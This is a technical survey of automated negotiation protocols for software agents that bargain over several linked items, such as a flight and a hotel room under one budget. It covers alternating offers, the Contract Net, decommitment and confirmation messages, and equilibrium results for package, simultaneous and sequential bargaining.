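# Negotiation protocols for software agents bargaining over several linked items

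## Negotiation rules, strategies and the ways items depend on each other

Automated negotiation is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies software agents that bargain for people or firms. The agents send each other proposals until they agree or one of them gives up. Researchers have applied it to online shopping, supply chains, company purchasing and load balancing on electricity grids. According to *Multi-deal Negotiation* (Baarslag, 2024), most of this research concerns either a single negotiation between two parties or several negotiations from which the agent needs only one deal, such as buying a product from the cheapest seller. Negotiation is harder when an agent needs several items at once and the value of each depends on the others.

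A traveller who wants to attend a conference might give an agent €900 for a flight and a hotel room. The agent has to settle the departure day, the fare, the check-in day and the price of the room, each of which is called an *issue*, or item. An *offer* proposes values for the issues under discussion, such as a Tuesday flight at €480. To compare outcomes, the agent needs a *utility function*, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how good it is for that agent. For example, a flight and a room that together cost no more than €900 might score 0.4, plus 0.1 for every €100 left over. A flight without a room, a room without a flight, or any pair that goes over budget would score 0. Staying at home and watching the talks online would score 0.4.

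Those numbers fix the agent's *reservation value*, the worst deal it would accept. Here that is 0.4, the score of a trip costing exactly €900, because anything lower is worse than staying at home. Theorems about negotiation often depend on this value. For example, *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* proves that agents using a particular method of generating offers will converge on a deal acceptable to all of them, provided that such a deal exists and that each agent will concede as far as its reservation value. The agent has a reservation value for the whole trip, but it can't set one for the room alone until it knows the fare. If the flight costs €480, the agent can pay up to €420 for the room; if the flight costs €600, it can pay only €300.

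A *protocol* is the set of public rules that determine who may send which message when, and at what point a deal binds. A *strategy* is an agent's private way of choosing among the moves the protocol allows. The airline's agent and the traveller's agent have to share a protocol, but neither needs to know anything about the other's strategy. Most later work builds on two protocols from the early 1980s.

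### Alternating offers

In the alternating-offers protocol, two agents take turns. One makes an offer, and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer or end the talks without a deal. A counter-offer gives the first agent the same three choices. For example, the traveller's agent might offer €400 for the Tuesday flight, the airline's agent might ask for €520, and the traveller's agent might then offer €450. If the airline's agent accepts, the fare is €450 and both sides have to honour it.

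*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines these rules formally for any number of parties. On the first turn of the negotiation, an agent may make an offer or walk away. On every later turn, an agent may also accept the most recent offer. Each new offer replaces the one before. The talks end when the parties agree, an agent walks away or a deadline passes, which can be a number of rounds or a length of clock time. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other parties have accepted it one after another, so with two parties a single acceptance is enough.

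These rules don't specify how much an agent should concede. In their experiments, Aydoğan and colleagues used a simple strategy in which the agent sets a target utility of 1 − √t and proposes any package that scores within 0.05 of it. They describe t as the remaining time, but this must be a slip, since the target would then rise. If t is the share of time elapsed, the target falls as it should, reaching 0.5 after a quarter of the time. A more stubborn agent could keep its target near 1 until the last seconds under the same protocol.

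The protocol also leaves open whether an offer covers all the issues as a package or one issue at a time. Game theorists have studied both procedures, building on *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which Rubinstein worked out how two players taking turns would divide a pie of size 1 when delay makes them worse off.

### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, started from a different problem. Smith had a network of computers, with no central controller, that needed to share out work among themselves. The running example was a set of sensors and processors spread over a large area and building a map of vehicle traffic. A computer with a task to give out acts as *manager* for that task, and a computer that takes it on acts as *contractor*. Any machine can play either role, and often plays both at once for different tasks. The exchange goes as follows:

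1. The manager broadcasts a task announcement. It contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a closing time.
2. Each idle machine that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received and may send a bid describing what it can offer. In the traffic example, the sensors bid to the nearest manager and list their position and equipment.
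3. The manager ranks the bids. If one is good enough it can award the contract at once, without waiting for the closing time. It can also pick several bidders.
4. The contractor does the work and reports back. It can split the task and announce the pieces itself, which makes it a manager in turn.

The opening message is now usually called a "call for proposals", a term from the standard that the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) published for this protocol. FIPA added explicit messages for rejecting and confirming, and automatic rejection of proposals that arrive after the deadline.

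The Contract Net lets the traveller's agent compare hotels quickly. The agent calls for proposals from ten hotels, perhaps gets six back by noon and picks one. It can't haggle in the basic version, because each hotel makes one proposal, which the agent can only accept or reject. FIPA's iterated version is closer to bargaining, because the manager can send the more promising bidders a revised call for better proposals.

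Bids are binding, which causes problems when items are linked. Smith allowed a machine to have several bids out at once, so it could win several contracts and would then work through them in order. Smith considered two ways to prevent this. Machines could refuse awards, which would add at least one message per transaction, or each could have only one bid outstanding, which would leave it idle until it learned that it had lost. Queuing works for computing jobs because the second job can wait, but a traveller who has won two rooms for the same night can't queue them. Smith wrote that the protocol suits problems that break into "relatively independent subtasks with little need for global information or synchronization", which does not describe booking a flight and a hotel under one budget.

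### Where linked items get hard

People use "interdependent" for at least three different difficulties, and a protocol that handles one may not help with the others.

*Issues can interact inside a single contract.* Suppose the hotel contract has five issues (room type, check-in day, price, breakfast and cancellation terms) with ten possible values each, which makes 100,000 possible packages. If the issues don't interact, the agent's utility is the sum of five separate scores. Fifty numbers then describe it completely, and the agent finds its favourite package by taking the best value of each issue. But free cancellation might be worth a lot if the check-in day could still change and nothing if the day is certain. When values depend on each other like this, fifty numbers are not enough, and in the worst case the agent needs a separate score for each of the 100,000 packages. The hotel's agent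 has its own scores and keeps them private. Aydoğan and colleagues ran their experiments with additive scores and between 216 and 2,304 possible outcomes, few enough for a program to list them all.

Deals with different partners can interact. If an agent is negotiating with three sellers, and each negotiation can end in any one of 100 deals or in no deal, there are 101 × 101 × 101 = 1,030,301 possible combinations. A fourth seller raises the total to about 104 million. The agent has to choose among these while all the talks are still going on, without knowing which deals will be available.

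Baarslag points out that when sellers offer the same item and differ on price, the buyer can sort them by price and fill its order from the cheapest first, which leaves far fewer options to check. If each of three sellers has up to 100 units, there are again 1,030,301 ways to split an order, but after sorting only about 300 are worth checking, roughly one for each total quantity. Baarslag adds that extending this to contracts with many issues, let alone issues that interact, remains to be done. Sorting by price also won't help the traveller's agent decide how much of the €900 to spend on the flight and how much on the hotel room, because they are different items.

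*The list of items can change during the talks.* The hotel's agent might reply that Tuesday is full and offer Wednesday with an airport transfer, which nobody had asked for. The traveller's utility function may have no score for a transfer, and the budget now has to cover three items. If the transfer comes in ten versions, the 100,000 hotel packages become a million. The protocol also needs a rule for whether an offer made before the transfer came up is still open, and what it now means. Talks that allow such additions are called *extensible*.

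### Several talks at once, and when a deal binds

A *centre agent* negotiates with several partners and cares about the combination of deals it ends up with. Each of its two-party negotiations is a *thread*. In Baarslag's proposed design, a buyer's agent has one negotiating program per seller and a *coordinator* above them. The coordinator turns the overall goal into a smaller goal for each thread and adjusts the plan as the programs report what kind of deal they expect. For example, if the airline program reports that the fare is heading for €600, the coordinator can tell the hotel program to aim below €300.

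This arrangement has a problem with *commitment*, the point at which an agent becomes bound by a deal. Under alternating offers, an acceptance binds both sides immediately, so if the agent sends offers to two hotels at once and both accept, it has booked two rooms. To be safe, it can only keep several offers open if it would be content for all of them to be accepted, which in practice means approaching hotels one by one. Baarslag argues that the standard protocol and many of its extensions cannot support fully concurrent purchasing, because agents cannot renew, retract or combine their offers.

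One of the two main fixes is to add a *confirm* message, so that after a hotel accepts, the deal binds only when the traveller's agent confirms it. The agent can then collect two acceptances and confirm one. This shifts the inconvenience to the hotel, which has to keep a room free while it waits for an answer.

The other repair is *decommitment*, which lets a party withdraw from a binding deal, often for a penalty. If the agent has bought the €480 flight and then finds one at €390, it gains €30 by switching when the penalty is €60. When the penalty is €100, switching would lose it €10, so it keeps the first flight. The penalty is hard to set. If it is close to zero, agents will take deals they don't intend to keep, and if it is very high, they will hesitate to commit to the flight before the room is settled, which is the problem decommitment was supposed to solve. Baarslag prefers protocols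 without a special withdrawal move, in which agents can retract and overwrite their earlier offers and then explicitly acknowledge an agreement when they reach one. FIPA explicitly left the effects of cancelling actions out of its Contract Net standard.

### A classification of dependence

The most careful attempt to sort these situations is *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* by Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2025). They searched Google Scholar for titles containing phrases such as "concurrent negotiation" and "multiple negotiations" and selected 22 papers, mostly from 2015 to 2024, with a few older classics. They describe every negotiation as a sequence of messages, each with a sender, a receiver, a time and a body. The body is either an offer or one of four words: accept, confirm, decommit or end. Almost all the protocols in the 22 papers use only these five types of message.

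About 40% of the protocols in the 22 papers (roughly nine) allow decommitment, and a third (about seven) require a confirming message. With so few papers, these percentages are only a rough guide to what researchers have tried and are little help in judging what works. A search by title will also have missed papers that describe the same situation in other words. An agent built for one of these protocols does seem to need changes to run under another.

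Florijn and colleagues sort the papers by the centre agent's utility function, first asking how many deals count at the end. In a *single-deal* negotiation, the agent talks to many partners but keeps one contract. Their example is a 2012 setting by Williams, Robu, Gerding and Jennings, where a buyer runs several negotiations at once. The final score is the utility of the contract the buyer keeps, multiplied by a time factor, minus a fixed penalty for each withdrawal. A contract worth 0.8 with a time factor of 0.9 and two withdrawals at 0.05 each would score 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. Nearly half of the papers study single-deal negotiation. The negotiations still affect each other, because an agent that already holds a decent contract can ask for more in the others. The traveller's problem is *multi-deal* because the traveller needs both a flight and a room.

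Next comes the question of whether each deal has a score of its own. The utility function is *local* if the overall score depends only on the separate scores of the separate deals:

u(x₁, …, xₘ) = f(u₁(x₁), …, uₘ(xₘ))

Here x₁ is the deal with the first partner, u₁ is its score, and f is any rule for combining the scores, such as adding them up or taking the highest. An agent that makes several deals and receives the value of its best one has a local function. Local functions are convenient because the coordinator can give each thread a target score, and the thread can use any existing two-party strategy to reach it. With a *global* function, there are no separate scores to assign. Florijn and colleagues cite a 2015 setting by Mansour and Kowalczyk in which a buyer purchases from several sellers out of one budget. The value of a €420 room there depends on how much of the budget the other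 sellers have already taken. Global functions always involve multiple deals, while local functions can be single-deal or multi-deal.

Three quarters of the papers with global functions add some form of constraint. In the strict form, which the survey calls a *validity constraint*, a set of deals has its ordinary score if it meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, which is how the traveller's function treats the budget. Florijn and colleagues divide these constraints further:

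- *Linear* constraints add up quantities across deals. A total budget is one. Another comes from Baarslag, Elfrink and colleagues (2021), in *Bargaining Chips*, where a buyer needs red, green and blue chips from three sellers and the totals must land within a tolerance of the target.
- *Non-linear* constraints cover more complicated relations. The survey's example is a fruit salad in which the ratio of bananas to pears must lie between 1:1 and 1:2.
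- *Alternative* constraints are conditions that don't fit either form, typically a demand for a complete set of items with nothing for a partial one. Mansour and Kowalczyk's buyer faces this as well, and so does the buyer in a 2017 study by Yu, Wong and Li.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The fruit-salad rule is equivalent to two linear conditions, that there be at least as many pears as bananas and at most twice as many. A budget in which both price and quantity are negotiable would be a better example of a nonlinear dependency, since it multiplies one issue by another. Florijn and colleagues acknowledge such unclear cases, noting that a demand for one deal with every seller, which they classified as alternative, becomes linear if one adds an issue recording which seller the deal is with.

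The last distinction is how adding a deal affects whether a set of deals is valid. In some settings an invalid set stays invalid whatever the agent adds. For example, no further purchase can bring an overspent budget's total down, so a program can discard any set over budget and every set built on it. In other settings a valid set stays valid. Yu, Wong and Li's buyer has to collect certain goods and may withdraw from deals, so an extra deal does no harm once the collection is complete. The buyer can therefore secure an acceptable set first and then look for improvements. Every paper in which valid sets stay valid allows decommitment.

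The flight and the hotel room fit neither pattern. A flight alone is invalid until a room is added, and a valid set of a flight and a room can become invalid if a second room pushes the total over €900. The traveller's agent can still discard any set over budget, but it can't rule out an incomplete trip or assume a complete one will stay valid if it adds more items. If it buys the flight first, the flight is worth nothing until the hotel agrees.

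## Equilibrium theory: settling items together, in parallel or in sequence

Under the alternating-offers protocol, an offer can cover all the issues or only some of them. Game theorists compare these options by finding the *equilibrium* of each, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both agents can work out the equilibrium, it predicts the deal they will make.

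*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011; first published in 2006) compares three procedures. In the *package deal*, every offer covers all the issues, and the partner accepts or rejects it as a whole. In the *simultaneous* procedure, the agents divide the issues into groups and negotiate the groups in parallel, independently of one another. In the *sequential* procedure, they negotiate the groups one after another. In both of these procedures, they bargain over each group as a package.

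### One pie, solved from the last round

Each issue is a pie of size 1, which agents A and B can cut in any proportion. They have n rounds and take turns proposing, starting with A. Each pie shrinks by a discount factor δ after every round and is worth nothing after the deadline.

The method is *backward induction*, which means solving the last round first. With only one round, A asks for the whole pie. B gets nothing whether it accepts or not, and Fatima and colleagues assume that it accepts. (In practice A would leave B a crumb.) With two rounds, B proposes last and would take everything, by then a pie of size δ. B will therefore refuse anything less than δ in round 1, so A offers exactly δ and keeps 1 − δ. With three rounds, A proposes last and would take δ². In round 2 B would have to give A that much and could keep δ − δ², so in round 1 A offers B δ − δ² and keeps 1 − δ + δ². For n rounds,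 A's share is

1 − δ + δ² − … ± δⁿ⁻¹

The agents always agree in round 1, and the later rounds matter only because they determine what an agent could get by rejecting an offer. When the pie shrinks slowly, the split depends almost entirely on who would propose last. At δ = 0.9, A keeps 0.10 of the pie if there are two rounds and 0.91 if there are three.

### Two pies, three procedures

Now suppose there are two pies. Pie 1 is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, and pie 2 is worth 1 point to A and 3 to B. A proposes in round 1 and B in round 2, the last round, and both pies halve in size after round 1.

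If the agents settle the pies separately, B can threaten to take each half-size pie in round 2, so A has to give B half of each pie in round 1. A's halves are worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 points to A, and B's are worth 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points to B.

In a package deal, B's threat is still worth 2 points, but A can choose how to make up those points. A gives up a third of a point for each point B gets from pie 2, and three points for each point B gets from pie 1. A therefore gives B two-thirds of pie 2, which is worth 2 points to B, and keeps all of pie 1 and the remaining third of pie 2, which are worth 3.33 points to A.

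The same rule works for any number of pies. The proposer ranks them by how much utility it loses for each point the partner gains. It then gives away slices, starting where it loses least, until the partner has as much as it could get by refusing. The computation for m pies and n rounds takes time proportional to m × n, so it is easy even for hundreds of pies.

With two rounds, A gets the whole gain from the package, because B's threat is worth the same under both procedures. With three rounds, A gets 3 points and B gets 1 if they settle the pies separately, but A gets 3.44 and B gets 1.67 if they settle them as a package. B now shares in the gain because it could also propose an efficient package in round 2, which makes its threat stronger.

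The sequential procedure does worst in the comparison by Fatima and colleagues. If the agents settle pie 1 in round 1 and then have up to two rounds for pie 2, with A proposing first again, pie 2 has halved by the time they start on it. Each agent then gets half of what is left.

| Procedure | A's points | B's points | Round of agreement | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package deal | 3.33 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
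| Simultaneous | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not in general |
| Sequential, pie 1 first | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1 and 2 | Not in general |

If the agents take pie 2 first, the sequential scores swap, so each agent wants to start with the pie it cares about more.

The sequential scores are the least reliable in the table. Fatima and colleagues solve each pie as if the other did not exist, but a refusal on pie 1 also delays pie 2, which B cares about most. If B refuses in round 1, it gets 0.5 points from pie 1 in round 2 and 0.375 from pie 2, which has shrunk to a quarter by round 3, for a total of 0.875. If B accepts, it gets 0.75 from pie 2 plus its share of pie 1. B should therefore accept as little as an eighth of pie 1, which would leave A with 2.88 points and B with 0.88. A would then prefer sequential talks to simultaneous ones, contrary to the paper's ranking. The package deal is still best for both.

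An efficient agreement can still be unfair. If each agent took its favourite pie whole, both would get 3 points and the total would be higher, but A has no reason to offer that. The equilibrium is unique only for a given first proposer. If B went first and A last, B would get the 3.33 points. When the agents value two pies in the same ratio, the proposer doesn't care which one it gives away first, so several packages can tie, but each agent values the tied packages equally.

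### When the agents don't know each other's scores

Fatima and colleagues then suppose that each agent's scores come from one of r possible lists, which game theorists call *types*. Both agents know all the lists and how likely each is, but each agent knows only its own type. The proposer works out the best package for every type its partner might be and sends the one with the highest average payoff. If the partner refuses, the proposer rules out that type and tries again on its next turn.

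In one of their examples, the first type of agent values the two pies at 1 and 2, and the second type values them at 5 and 1. There are again two rounds, and the pies halve in size after the first. A is the first type and believes there is a 90% chance that B is the second. A package that either type would accept would leave A with 1.5 points. A package aimed at the second type would leave A with 2.4 points if B accepts, for an expected 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 points, so A offers that one. If B is in fact the first type, it refuses and takes both half-size pies in round 2, and A gets nothing.

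B gets 1.5 points in that unlucky case. A could have given B the same 1.5 in round 1 and kept 1.5 for itself, so the outcome is inefficient. Fatima and colleagues still list the package deal as Pareto optimal under uncertainty. Their proof applies to each offer, judged by expected scores, so the deal the agents reach can still be inefficient.

Because the proposer rules out one type every other round, the agents agree by round 2r − 1 or by the deadline, whichever comes first. With five types, that could be as late as round 9. The same limit applies to simultaneous talks, while sequential talks may need that long for each group. If only one agent is uncertain, the limits don't change, because that agent needs as many refusals to learn its partner's type. In this analysis, the package deal gives each agent the highest expected score in both cases.

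Not all earlier economic models favor the package deal. Inderst (2000) found it best in a model without deadlines. In Bac and Raff (1996), one agent is unsure how patient the other is, and sequential talks can be better under certain conditions. In Busch and Horstmann (1997), two pies become available at different times, and the agents may disagree about the order. The package deal seems safest when every issue is available to negotiate from the start and the agents know how patient their partners are.

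### Issues that depend on each other

The 2006 paper has a section on interdependent issues, but the dependence in it is very mild. An agent's score for its share x_c of pie c is

K_c x_c + Σ_j χ_j (x_c − x_j)

K_c is the value of the pie itself, and the χ terms reward or penalise having more of pie c than of pie j. Summed over all m pies, this becomes

Σ_c (K_c + X − mχ_c) x_c

where X is the sum of the χ's. That is an ordinary weighted sum again. For example, an agent with K = (3, 1) and χ = (0.5, 0) behaves exactly like one that values the pies at 2.5 and 1.5 and sees no connection between them. An extra slice of pie 1 is worth the same to it however the agents divide pie 2.

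The earlier proofs therefore carry over almost unchanged. One step fails because the new weights can be negative. Fatima and colleagues still have the last proposer take every pie whole, but it would do better to give any pie it doesn't want to a partner who does.

The traveller's flight and hotel room don't fit this formula, because the room is worth nothing without the flight. Fatima and colleagues expect their results on timing to hold for scores that are not weighted sums. But they say the proposer would have to use approximate methods to find a good package, so the package deal might not be efficient.

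Scafeş and Bădică's *Computing Equilibria for Constraint-based Negotiation Games with Interdependent Issues* treats a stronger kind of dependence. An agent has a list of weighted constraints, and a deal's score is the total weight of the constraints it meets. Each constraint gives one interval per issue, such as "x between 41 and 86 and y between 5 and 78". Their example has seven constraints on two issues that run from 0 to 100. With y fixed at 65, a deal meets three constraints at x = 20, two at x = 30, four at x = 45 and three at x = 55, so an agent can't rely on moving x in one direction to raise its score.

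To find the equilibrium, the program builds a graph with a point for every constraint of either agent and a line between any two constraints that one deal can meet together. If every two intervals in a set overlap, they all share a common point, so a single deal can meet all the constraints in a fully connected set. The equilibrium deal corresponds to one of the *maximal cliques*, the fully connected sets to which no other constraint can be added. The program lists these sets and then runs backward induction over the list.

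If the agents have 40 constraints between them, there are at most 40² = 1,600 such sets for two issues, and at most about 102 million for five. The method is exact and fast for contracts with few issues. It can't represent a budget directly, because "fare plus room at most €900" can't be written as a separate interval for each price. The traveller's agent would have to approximate it with several constraints, such as one for a fare up to €480 with a room up to €420, and another for a fare up to €600 with a room up to €300.

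### Issues that nobody can cut

A hotel room or a delivery job usually goes whole to one side or the other. *Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) studies bargaining over indivisible items like these. If the pies in the two-pie example are indivisible, A can no longer give B two-thirds of pie 2, so it gives B all of it, and both agents score 3.

They adopt the package deal for its efficiency and don't compare it with separate talks. If the agents settle each indivisible pie separately, B can refuse in round 1 and take the whole pie in round 2, so B will accept only the whole pie. A has to give up both pies, and B scores 4 to A's 0. B would prefer separate talks, so the result that the package deal suits both agents doesn't extend to indivisible issues.

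The calculation also gets harder, because the proposer has to choose which whole pies to give away so that the partner gets enough and the proposer loses as little as possible. This is the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of items. Thirty pies can be allocated in over a billion ways. But if the scores are modest whole numbers and all the pies shrink at the same rate, standard dynamic programming finds the exact answer quickly.

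For other cases, Fatima and colleagues use an approximation method that keeps the relative error below any chosen ε. Computing the first offer takes time proportional to nm/ε², so cutting the error from 5% to 1% takes 25 times as long. They show that the resulting strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

The paper also covers issues that turn up one at a time. The agents learn what an issue is worth to each of them only when they reach it, they can't reopen it later, and failing to agree on one issue ends the talks on all the rest. The proposer keeps or gives away each issue according to a threshold that it sets from the expected values of future issues. The expected loss from not knowing everything in advance grows at most as the square root of the number of issues, so the limit on the loss per issue falls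 as issues are added. Both agents must still know from the start how many issues there will be and how their values are distributed, so the model doesn't cover unexpected additions, such as a hotel offering an airport transfer partway through the talks.

### Which issues to include

The procedures above take the list of issues as given. *Optimal Negotiation of Multiple Issues in Incomplete Information Settings* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) models a buyer and a seller who may differ over which of two issues to discuss. Which issues each side wants to discuss depends on whether each issue has a *zone of agreement*, a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal.

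If each of two issues has an outcome that both agents would accept on that issue alone, both agents want both issues on the agenda, and neither does worse with a package deal than with parallel talks. If only one issue has such an outcome, the agents may disagree about the agenda. Suppose a traveller and a hotel can agree on a room price, and the traveller would also like free cancellation, which the hotel would never grant on its own. The traveller gains from adding cancellation, because the hotel may concede it to save the sale, but the hotel would rather discuss only the price. If neither side would accept any outcome on the extra issue, both prefer to leave it out.

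Negotiating two issues together can produce a deal even when neither has a zone of agreement on its own. Suppose free cancellation is worth €50 to the traveller and costs the hotel €20, while payment in advance costs the traveller €30 and is worth €60 to the hotel. If neither side may pay cash for a concession, both issues fail when discussed separately, because each would leave one side worse off. Agreeing to both leaves the traveller €20 better off and the hotel €40 better off.

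Fatima and colleagues point out that agents may want the same agenda without knowing it, because each lacks information about the other. They leave the design of a mechanism for finding this out to later work, and they give no rule for settling a disagreement over the agenda. Their analysis covers only two issues.

### Bargaining over plans, and over hundreds of goods

Items can also be linked when carrying out one deal gets in the way of another. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have agents bargain over a *joint plan*, a sequence of actions for each agent that leads to a state both want. Each agent's part of the plan is a role with a cost. To share the work fairly, the agents agree on a lottery over who takes which role.

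In one example, two agents each want to place a block on top of another block. Either could do this alone in two moves, but each would use the other's block as its base. The best plan that satisfies both takes eight moves, split into roles of six and two moves. If the goals are worth 3 moves to the first agent and 6 to the second, the agents have a surplus of 3 + 6 − 8 = 1 to share. The first agent takes the short role with probability 7/8 and the long one with probability 1/8, and each agent gains half a move on average.

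Such a deal exists exactly when, in some joint plan, the two roles together cost no more than the two goals together are worth, and the cheaper role costs no more than the less valuable goal is worth. The model assumes that either agent can perform either role at the same cost and that both keep their commitments after the lottery. Zlotkin and Rosenschein do not address how the agents would find the plan, and finding it would be much of the work for a real trip or supply chain.

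Bundling can also hurt the buyer. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies a seller who makes all the offers, cannot promise to hold its prices, and faces a buyer who can wait. The buyer's values for the goods are private and independent. Suppose each is €40 or €80 with equal chance, so the average is €60. If they negotiate each good separately and are very patient, the buyer holds out for price cuts and the seller gets about €40 per good. If the seller can offer all the goods as one bundle, and the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the players' patience, the seller gets about €60 per good and the buyer gets almost nothing.

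Bundling has this effect because the seller can't tell what one good is worth to the buyer but can predict the average over many goods. The value of one good varies by about €20 around the mean, and the average of 100 varies by about €2. If the seller can revise its offers extremely often relative to the number of goods, the result reverses and the seller is back at €40. Almost no value is lost in either case, so bundling only moves money from the buyer to the seller. In the pie model, by contrast, bundling created value because the agents wanted different things and could trade one pie for another.

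### What the agents would have to know

In the 2006 model, both agents know the deadline, the discount factors, the number of issues and every list of scores that the other might have. Fatima and colleagues cite a companion study of independent issues in which the agents are instead uncertain about deadlines. Its results also favour the package deal. They leave uncertainty about discount factors to future work.

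Small mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose that in the two-pie package A believes there are three rounds when there are only two. A offers B 1.67 points, and B refuses because it expects to take 2 in round 2. B then claims both pies, A refuses because it expects a third round, and both agents end up with nothing. Errors about scores do similar damage, since the equilibrium offer gives the partner exactly as much as it would get by refusing. If B can get 2.1 points by refusing and A thinks it can get only 2, B turns the offer down. A should therefore offer slightly more than its estimate. Offering B 2.1 points instead of 2 lowers A's own score by only 0.03, from 3.33 to 3.30.

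Each agent computes the equilibrium itself, including its partner's side. A neutral program could do it once for both, but it would need their true scores, and the agents have reason to misreport them. If B told the program that it valued both pies at 3, the program would set B's threat at 3 points and give B all of pie 2. B would then really get 3 points, instead of the 2 it would get by reporting honestly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found the same problem when agents declare how much their goals are worth. They compared a strict mechanism with a tolerant one and found that the strict one was more stable but less efficient.

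The package deal also needs a single partner who controls all the issues. A traveller could negotiate one with a tour operator that sells both flights and rooms. An airline and an unrelated hotel can't trade a higher fare for a cheaper room, so the traveller's agent has to make that trade-off itself across two separate negotiations.

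## Message rules for several negotiations at once, and proofs that they do not get stuck

An agent that bargains separately with an airline and a hotel has to decide when to commit to each. Smith's Contract Net leaves little room for that decision, because a bid binds the bidder. The trouble starts as soon as a supplier hears from two buyers. Suppose a hotel has one room left for Tuesday night:

1. At 10:00 Ana's agent calls for proposals, with a closing time of noon.
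2. At 10:05 the hotel bids €400.
3. At 10:10 Ben's agent calls for proposals for the same night, with a closing time of 10:30. Ben would pay €450.
4. By 10:30 the hotel has to answer Ben. If it bids and both buyers award it the contract, it owes two rooms and has to break its word to one of them. If it stays silent, it loses Ben.
5. At noon Ana's agent gives its contract to a cheaper hotel.

A hotel that kept its promise to Ana now has an empty room, although Ben would have paid €50 more than the price it quoted her. Buyers suffer too, because hotels that expect this will bid late or not at all.

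### Provisional bids and provisional awards

Aknine, Pinson and Shakun (2004) proposed a repair in *An Extended Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocol*, which extends the Contract Net by splitting both the bid and the award into a provisional step and a final one. Billington, Gupta and Gallasch (2008) describe the messages in detail in *Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol*.

Suppose three hotels answer Ana's announcement with *pre-bids* of €420, €410 and €400. Ana's agent sends a *provisional grant* to the cheapest and a *provisional reject* to the others. The €400 hotel replies with a *definitive bid*, which may differ from its pre-bid, and the other two may send better pre-bids. If one of those drops to €390 while the definitive bid stays at €400, Ana's agent turns down the definitive bid, provisionally grants the €390 pre-bid and repeats the process. The talks end when the agent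 sends a *confirm grant* to one hotel and a *confirm reject* to the rest, or when it has rejected every bidder.

The hotel with one room can now send pre-bids to both Ana and Ben, because only a confirmed grant commits it. It still has a problem if both buyers send provisional grants at the same moment, since the rules call for a definitive bid in reply to each. It could send Ana a definitive bid of €900 in the hope that she rejects it, but this is clumsy, and she might accept if she is desperate.

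Under these rules, the buyer can haggle only by rejecting bids until better ones arrive. This limit matters more when a contract has several issues, because the hotel can't tell from a rejection whether the price or the cancellation terms were the problem.

### Two-phase commit with haggling

Databases solve a similar problem with *two-phase commit*, a procedure for making one change in several places. A coordinating program asks each database whether it can make the change, and a database that answers yes must remain able to make it. If every answer is yes, the coordinator orders the change; otherwise it tells all the databases to drop it.

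Dang and Huhns (2005), in *An Extended Protocol for Multiple-Issue Concurrent Negotiation*, combined this idea with the extended Contract Net and alternating offers. Their protocol is for markets where buyers and sellers each talk to several partners about several issues. It has seven messages, which line up closely with those of the extended Contract Net:

| Step | Extended Contract Net | Dang and Huhns |
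|---|---|---|
| Opening | Task announcement | Propose |
| Tentative offer | Pre-bid | Counterpropose (either side) |
| Tentative yes | Provisional grant | Pre-accept |
| Tentative no | Provisional reject | Prereject |
| Final offer | Definitive bid | Formally propose |
| Final yes | Confirm grant | Accept |
| Final no | Confirm reject | Reject |

Suppose Ana's agent is bargaining with North Hotel and South Hotel, while Ben's agent is bargaining with North. An offer is acceptable if it is the best one the agent currently has and at least as good for the agent as the offer it was about to make. When South makes Ana such an offer, her agent pre-accepts it and pre-rejects North. Ben's agent then pre-accepts North's offer. North sends Ben a formal proposal and pre-rejects Ana, while South sends Ana a formal proposal. Both buyers accept, and Ana sends North a final rejection. North did not have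 to wait for Ana to finish with South before closing with Ben.

A seller might try to scare off its rivals with a generous offer in the first stage and then make a worse formal proposal. Dang and Huhns have agents reject any formal proposal worse than the offer they pre-accepted and pre-accept the best remaining counterproposal instead.

The second stage resembles the last round of a first-price auction. *Concurrent Multiple-Issue Negotiation for Internet-Based Services* (Dang and Huhns, 2006) also argues that a prerejected seller whose offer is already close to its limit has a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, which is to reveal that limit. This looks too strong. A hotel that can't go below €390 gains nothing by winning at €390, but if it bids €395 it might still win and keep €5.

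The protocol also borrows only part of two-phase commit from databases. A database that has answered yes can't back out, but a seller can lose its pre-accepted status when a rival improves its offer. More importantly, two-phase commit ensures that several changes either all take effect or all fail, while this protocol helps each agent choose one partner from many. A traveller who needs both a flight and a room would want the original rule, with the airline and the hotel holding their offers until the agent confirms both or neither. Dang and Huhns leave services that combine several providers to future work.

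### Paying to leave, or paying to wait

Other designs instead use decommitment, which lets agents withdraw from a deal. *A heuristic model for concurrent bilateral negotiations in incomplete information settings* (Nguyen, 2005) uses a coordinator to steer several negotiations towards a single good deal, and adds a commitment model to make the agents more flexible. Dang and Huhns describe an earlier version by Nguyen and Jennings, in which a deal bound the seller until the buyer had finished all its other negotiations. To make this fairer, Nguyen and Jennings let the seller withdraw too, for a penalty computed beforehand. Dang and Huhns object that a seller with only one buyer has no better deal to leave for, so it would never pay the penalty. They add that breaking a deal damages an agent's reputation.

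With two buyers, the seller does have a reason to break a deal. If the hotel has promised Ana the room for €400 and Ben offers €450, it gains by switching as long as the penalty it pays Ana is below €50. If Ana can find an equivalent room for €440, the switch costs her €40 before the penalty. Any penalty between €40 and €50 then leaves everyone at least as well off as before.

The same penalty works badly when items are linked. Suppose Ana has already bought a non-refundable flight for €480 and there are no other rooms in town. Losing the room also wastes the flight, and a €45 penalty covers only a small part of that loss. A penalty that matched the real damage would depend on what else Ana has bought, which the hotel can't see and Ana has a reason to exaggerate.

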